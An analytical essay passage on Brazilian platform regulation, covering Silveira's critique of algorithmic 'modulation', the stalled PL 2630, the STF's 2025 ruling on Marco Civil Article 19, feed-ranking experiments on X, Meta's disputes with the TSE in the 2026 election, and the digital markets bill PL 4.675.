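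Silveira said social networks urgently needed transparency and limits. He argued that platforms had entered people's lives much more deeply than the television network Globo had, and were reorganizing social life. He said that users produce the content on Google, Twitter and TikTok, while the companies control "what will be more or less seen", how many times people see it and how it is distributed. This control is what he means by modulation.

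Silveira argued that regulation was necessary to prevent disinformation and reduce the companies' power. He also wanted to keep Brazilian children's data from leaving the country and to let people know which data the companies combine about them. He said nobody knows what Facebook does with this information. As a university professor, he had to go through an ethics committee to do research, and he asked what the companies had to go through.

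For example, if Silveira wanted to find out whether gloomy posts make teenagers stay online longer, he would have to submit a plan, explain the risks and obtain consent before showing anyone any posts. A platform could test the same thing by adjusting the feed for a group of users, who might never know.

A shop can also move its sweets nearer the till without a committee's approval, and a company that needed approval for every change to its ranking could hardly operate. The committee would also gain considerable power over what people see. The comparison therefore works better as an argument for outside scrutiny than as a model for it. The risk assessments and annual audits in Silva's text would have been a looser form of review, mostly after the fact. In his quoted remarks, Silveira does not name any clause that would have kept children's data in Brazil.

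His first reason is slightly at odds with his 2020 remark that people who wanted to fight fake news by weakening the Marco Civil were naive. He had held the second reason, company power, since 2017.

In the article, the reporter, not Silveira, also says that Google had begun boosting content against the bill and that its search engine was recommending hostile criticism of President Lula's government. The second claim goes beyond the nine NetLab findings that Moraes reproduced, which concern the bill. Silveira mentions Google only as one of several platforms, and he has no other known remarks on either company's campaign or on the orders against them. He could not have been responding to Telegram's message, which came three days later.

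### Is a platform's lobbying different from an editorial?

Newspapers campaign too, and they had money at stake in the bill. On 2 May a deputy read out Globo group headlines supporting it and called the dispute a fight over a protected market, according to a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados (2023). Adriana Ventura, a deputy from the liberal party Novo, later told Silva in a debate that the traditional media also abused their power over information. Congresso em Foco's *Big techs praticaram abuso de poder contra PL das Fake News* reports his reply that one wrong does not justify another. He thereby conceded, perhaps without intending to, that the traditional media had also done wrong, although nobody was proposing to fine Globo by the hour.

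Coutinho and Kira think a printed newspaper would not have faced suspension for publishing what Telegram sent. On this view, Google's link was an editorial, because the company put its opinion on its own front page and the linked article carried a Google director's name. No newspaper has to offer its front page to its opponents, and having many readers does not normally reduce anyone's freedom to express an opinion.

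Santini and colleagues reply that nobody else could have used the same means at any price. Supporters of the bill could buy an advertisement on Facebook, as Google did, or write to Folha, but they could not buy the space under Google's search box or a banner inside every YouTube creator's account. Corrêa da Luz added that people rely on these services to find information and do not expect a party to the dispute to have arranged it. Someone who dislikes an editorial can buy another paper, but 97% of Brazilians who search the internet use Google, by the figure he cites.

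Both answers are right, but about different acts. The home page link and Telegram's message were open advocacy, and differed from an editorial mainly in having a much larger audience. The unlabelled advertisements broke a rule that any advertiser could break. Secretly changing the order of search results would differ in kind, because readers can discount an opinion only if they know it is one, and a list of results does not look like an opinion. Silveira described this power on 6 May. NetLab's evidence against Google was weakest on this point, and only an inspection of the ranking system could have strengthened it.

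Laurindo "Lalo" Leal Filho, a retired professor who spoke alongside Silveira, suggested comparing the platforms to broadcasters instead. He recalled that people had worried about the BBC in the 1920s because one man could enter millions of homes at once, and that democracies had regulated broadcasting ever since. In reach, the platforms are more like television and radio stations than newspapers. But a broadcaster's programme is the same for everyone, so a regulator can watch it. A platform's feed or page of results may differ from one user to the next, so the regulator would need access to the system that selects the content.

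## Responsibility for amplification: his argument, and Brazil's rules since the bill stalled

In a column for Latinoamérica21 two years after his talk in São Paulo, Silveira made a broader case for regulating what platforms amplify. The column, *Without regulation, digital platforms amplify conflicts and undermine freedom and democracy*, is dated 8 May 2025 and does not mention PL 2630. Its English version is a proofread machine translation, so the wording is only approximately his.

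He begins by arguing that the companies people communicate through are not neutral, because they manage the flow of opinions. They do this with the kind of profiling he had described in his work on modulation. Advertising pays for it, so platforms count whatever generates engagement as "good information", including exaggerations, mutual attacks and lies.

Silveira defines democratic freedom as symmetrical, meaning that everyone has an equal right to it. He thinks Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and equates regulation with censorship, has another kind in mind, in which the powerful feel free only if they can use all their power. Silveira argues that where an owner can change the rules without notice or debate, money rules rather than freedom of expression. On this view, public rules would protect free speech. He also cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who considered conflict a necessary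 part of social life but destructive where society had no means of regulating it.

The column is weakest on remedies. Silveira calls for regulating the "mega-oligopolies" and ensuring the quality and integrity of information, but he does not say who would judge quality. This omission is awkward because he had warned against a "ministry of truth".

He also attributes two motives to the owners, profit and the spread of their own worldview, which would lead them to promote different posts. A company that only wanted attention would promote angry posts from the left and the right alike, while an owner with a cause would favour one side even if the platform lost some attention. Silveira argues for the second motive with rhetorical questions, such as who could believe that Meta won't favour ideas like Donald Trump's. In 2020 he admitted that outsiders could not prove such a bias.

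### Two experiments on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties' supporters.

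In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the ranking of posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X with software that moved these posts up or down in their feeds. Seeing fewer of them made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

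The two experiments show that ranking can change political attitudes, which Silveira could not show in 2020. The first supports his suspicion of a political tilt better than his claim that platforms amplify conflict. It does not show that anyone intended the tilt, since conservative posts may simply have drawn more engagement. The second shows that hostile posts have a small effect, but not that X's own ranking favours them. Both involved American users of one network, so they provide little evidence about Facebook or Instagram in Brazil.

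### Ranking, choice and the power of the state

Every feed has to put posts in some order. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often, so no platform could obey a law that required its feed to have no influence. Silveira's first premise therefore holds only in part: whoever chooses the order has power, which users might want to inspect or refuse. Fernanda Rodrigues, who directs the Brazilian research institute IRIS, asked for something like this in September 2026. NovoEste's *Especialistas defendem maior regulação de plataformas digitais* (2026) reports her call for minimum rules that would let people opt out of "standardized" content and keep discriminatory bias out of recommendations.

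Changing what the ranking rewards is a more ambitious remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* recommends rewarding productive interactions instead of giving divisive content wider distribution. This would address Silveira's complaint directly, but a campaign against police violence may also be divisive, and someone would have to decide whether it deserved less reach.

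Users contribute to amplification, since a person who lingers over quarrels will probably be shown more of them. But users' preferences cannot explain the results of the first experiment on X, which assigned feeds at random. TikTok says, according to the German broadcaster DW, that platforms have no interest in an environment full of disinformation and are trying to reduce it. That is plausible up to a point, because advertisers dislike appearing beside abuse.

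Silveira's column does not explain how to keep governments from abusing their power over platforms. Chatham House's *Digital platform regulation* (2023) warns that without strong democratic institutions and proper checks, such rules are likely to chill free expression. *How Liberal-Democratic Governments Act Now* reports that politicians in both strong and weak countries have used regulation, or the threat of it, to make platforms serve their party, and gives India under Narendra Modi as an example. Brazil came uncomfortably close to this in May 2023, when a ministry ordered Google to publish arguments for a bill the government supported. Silveira could have answered the concern with his own definition of freedom. If nobody should be free to use all their power without restriction, that applies to a minister as much as to Musk, and it is a reason to give enforcement to a body that neither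 controls.

### How the Supreme Court replaced the bill

The Chamber never voted on PL 2630. After heavy lobbying by the technology companies and Musk's escalating attacks on Justice Moraes, the Chamber's leaders took the bill off the agenda. In April 2024 Arthur Lira announced a working group to reconsider it, but the group produced nothing. This account comes from Artigo 19, a free-expression organisation named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not the one in the Marco Civil.

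The STF meanwhile had two appeals before it about Article 19. One concerned a fake Facebook profile used to insult people, and the other a group on the old network Orkut where members disparaged a teacher. In June 2025 the court declared the article partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. The court then wrote rules to apply until Congress legislates.

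When a platform receives a notice about most kinds of illegal content, it must now decide whether the complaint is justified. If it leaves the post up and a judge later finds that it should have come down, the platform is liable. The main exception is defamation and other crimes against honour, which remain under the old rule, so the defamed butcher in Santo André would still need a court order. Once a court has found a post illegal, though, a notice is enough to require the removal of identical copies. The old rule also still applies to private email and messages between individuals, but the court did not say whether a very large WhatsApp group counts as private.

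How a post spreads can also affect the platform's liability. Suppose a man uploads a video offering forged vaccination certificates for sale, and a few hundred people see it without him paying to promote it. The platform becomes liable only if somebody notifies it and it wrongly leaves the video up.

If he pays to boost the video, the court presumes the platform is responsible, even if nobody has complained. The platform can rebut this by proving it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to remove the video. According to Artigo 19, the presumption covers any kind of illegal content, so it would apply to a boosted libel too.

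Now suppose he pays nothing, but the platform's recommendation software shows the video to a million people. The presumption that applies to boosting also applies to an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)", so the answer depends on whether the court meant that phrase to cover recommendation systems. Artigo 19 considers that reading but thinks the phrase most plausibly means automated accounts. If Artigo 19 is right, the platform can wait for a notice, just as it could when the video had a few hundred viewers.

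The court thus drew roughly the same line between paid and unpaid reach as PL 2630 had. One practical argument for this is that a platform can check an advertisement before accepting the money but can hardly check every post its software might recommend. The distinction satisfies Silveira's 2017 objection to boosting but does not cover most of what he calls modulation.

The rule on "systemic failure" comes closer. It applies to the mass circulation of certain grave kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, incitement to racism, child sexual abuse material, and crimes against women or democratic institutions. A platform is liable, even if no one has notified it, when it has not taken adequate measures to prevent and remove such content. Under PL 2630, platforms would have been liable for breaching a similar duty of care only during temporary security protocols, but the court set no such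 limit. Since posts often reach a mass audience through recommendations, a platform might have to change how it ranks posts to comply. However, the rule would not cover the forged certificates or a lawful post that set neighbours against each other.

Artigo 19 fears that the ruling will lead platforms to delete lawful speech. It gives the example of posts in favour of decriminalizing drugs, which are legal but have determined opponents who could organize a flood of notices. Under the rule on systemic failure, an author can have a post restored by proving in court that it was lawful, but the platform owes no compensation for removing it. This favours removal, though nobody has yet measured how many lawful posts are lost as a result. It is also hard to reconcile with Silveira's view in 2017 that judges should make such decisions.

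The federal government added decrees on the Marco Civil in 2026, and these now face a court challenge. In November, Moreira wrote in *Moderação algorítmica ideal ou como se equilibrar na corda bamba* (2026) that Brazilian regulation punishes failures to remove content, while protection against excessive removal still depends on the courts.

The STF also required platforms to publish annual reports on the notices they receive, their advertisements and their boosted posts. A platform's representative in Brazil must be able to tell "competent authorities" how it profiles users and manages systemic risks. But the court did not name those authorities, and the reports need not explain how platforms rank unpaid posts. None of these duties matches the annual independent audit in PL 2630. Maranhão and Melo (2026), in *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?*, conclude that the courts are treating the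 symptom while Brazil still lacks a law that imposes transparency on platforms. Artigo 19 similarly argues that removing posts comes at the end of a process whose core is the commercial software that decides what to promote.

### Meta and the 2026 election

The STF left election rules to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which in October 2026 had to deal with a suspicion about Meta that Silveira had already voiced. President Lula faced a runoff on 25 October against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president. On 14 October Lula's lawyers accused Meta of "algorithmic selectivity", according to Crítica's *Campanha de Lula vai ao TSE após IA da Meta restringir buscas* (2026). They said Meta was restricting the delivery of Lula's posts, and that its AI assistant refused to make images about him but made them for his opponent. They had already told the court about at least 255 fake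 profiles working against the campaign.

The next day, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge in charge of the case, ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally until the runoff. He set a fine of R$500,000 (about US$93,000) for each day it disobeyed, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Meta acepta que un error perjudicó a Lula pero niega interferir* (2026).

Meta denied taking sides and said its systems do not rank content by political ideology. It admitted some errors, which *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições* (Abrão, 2026) describes. On 23 September, it had disabled the advertising account of President Lula's campaign for a little over an hour. An automated sweep for fraudulent advertisements about government programmes had wrongly flagged a genuine campaign advertisement as fake. Meta was running the sweep under an agreement with the federal government's legal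 office, and said the agreement provided for the possibility of such mistakes. If Meta's account is accurate, the episode is a small case of the over-removal that Artigo 19 fears.

Meta explained the images by saying that the assistant blocked "Lula" and "Flávio Bolsonaro" but could miss a common first name combined with a candidate's election number. "Flávio" and a number could therefore produce a poster, as could "Luiz" and Lula's number. By this account, the assistant had the same gap for both candidates, and comparing "Lula" with "Flávio" meant comparing a blocked word with an unblocked one.

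Neither explanation settles the more important accusation, that Meta showed Lula's posts to fewer people. To test it, an expert would need to know how many people each candidate's posts would have reached under the usual ranking. Equal reach would prove little, because candidates have different followings and some posts are more interesting than others. But the procedure the campaign used does not allow expert examination. According to TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a complainant must bring ready-made proof, which is hard when the data belong to the company under suspicion.

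The full court had confirmed 17 orders against Meta, some of them requiring reports broken down by candidate. On 10 November it unanimously fined the company R$7.5 million (Alves, 2026, *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões*). The judges found that Meta had missed deadlines and provided information that was incomplete and lacked transparency, according to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026). The fine is evidence that Meta obstructed scrutiny, but it does not establish that the company's algorithm favoured Flávio Bolsonaro. By mid-November, Meta faced 11 cases at the TSE over the presidential election, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026).

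The TSE's orders dealt more directly with unpaid amplification than any other measure since 2023. They were temporary, and the court improvised them in the last days of a campaign at one candidate's request. Silveira is not known to have commented on this dispute, the STF's ruling, the decrees or the competition bill now before Congress.

### The digital markets bill

That bill, PL 4.675 of 2025, has passed the Chamber. The version the government introduced would create a digital markets unit inside CADE, Brazil's competition authority, with power to impose special obligations on the largest platforms. In *PL 4.675*, Oscar Vilhena Vieira (2026), a legal scholar and not the senator of the same surname who introduced PL 2630, defends the bill as a constitutional way to strengthen action against abuse of economic power.

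Melo (2026) reports in *Organizações lançam carta defendendo projeto que regula mercados digitais*, an article on a public letter supporting the bill, that deputies aligned with the technology companies call the bill "censorship 2.0". The label revives the language used against PL 2630 in 2023, but it fits this bill less well because competition law concerns how a company treats rivals and customers, not which posts are illegal.

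Competition could still affect amplification indirectly. Artigo 19 wants the law to separate hosting posts from selecting them, so that a user could stay on Instagram, for example, but let another organisation arrange the feed. It also wants networks to be interoperable, so that people on one could communicate with people on another. A user who distrusted Meta's ranking could then leave it without losing contact with her friends, and no official would have to decide what she should see. This would reduce the platforms' power over visibility, which Silveira has criticised since 2017. It might do less to reduce conflict, since a rival feed funded by advertising would have the same reason to promote quarrels.
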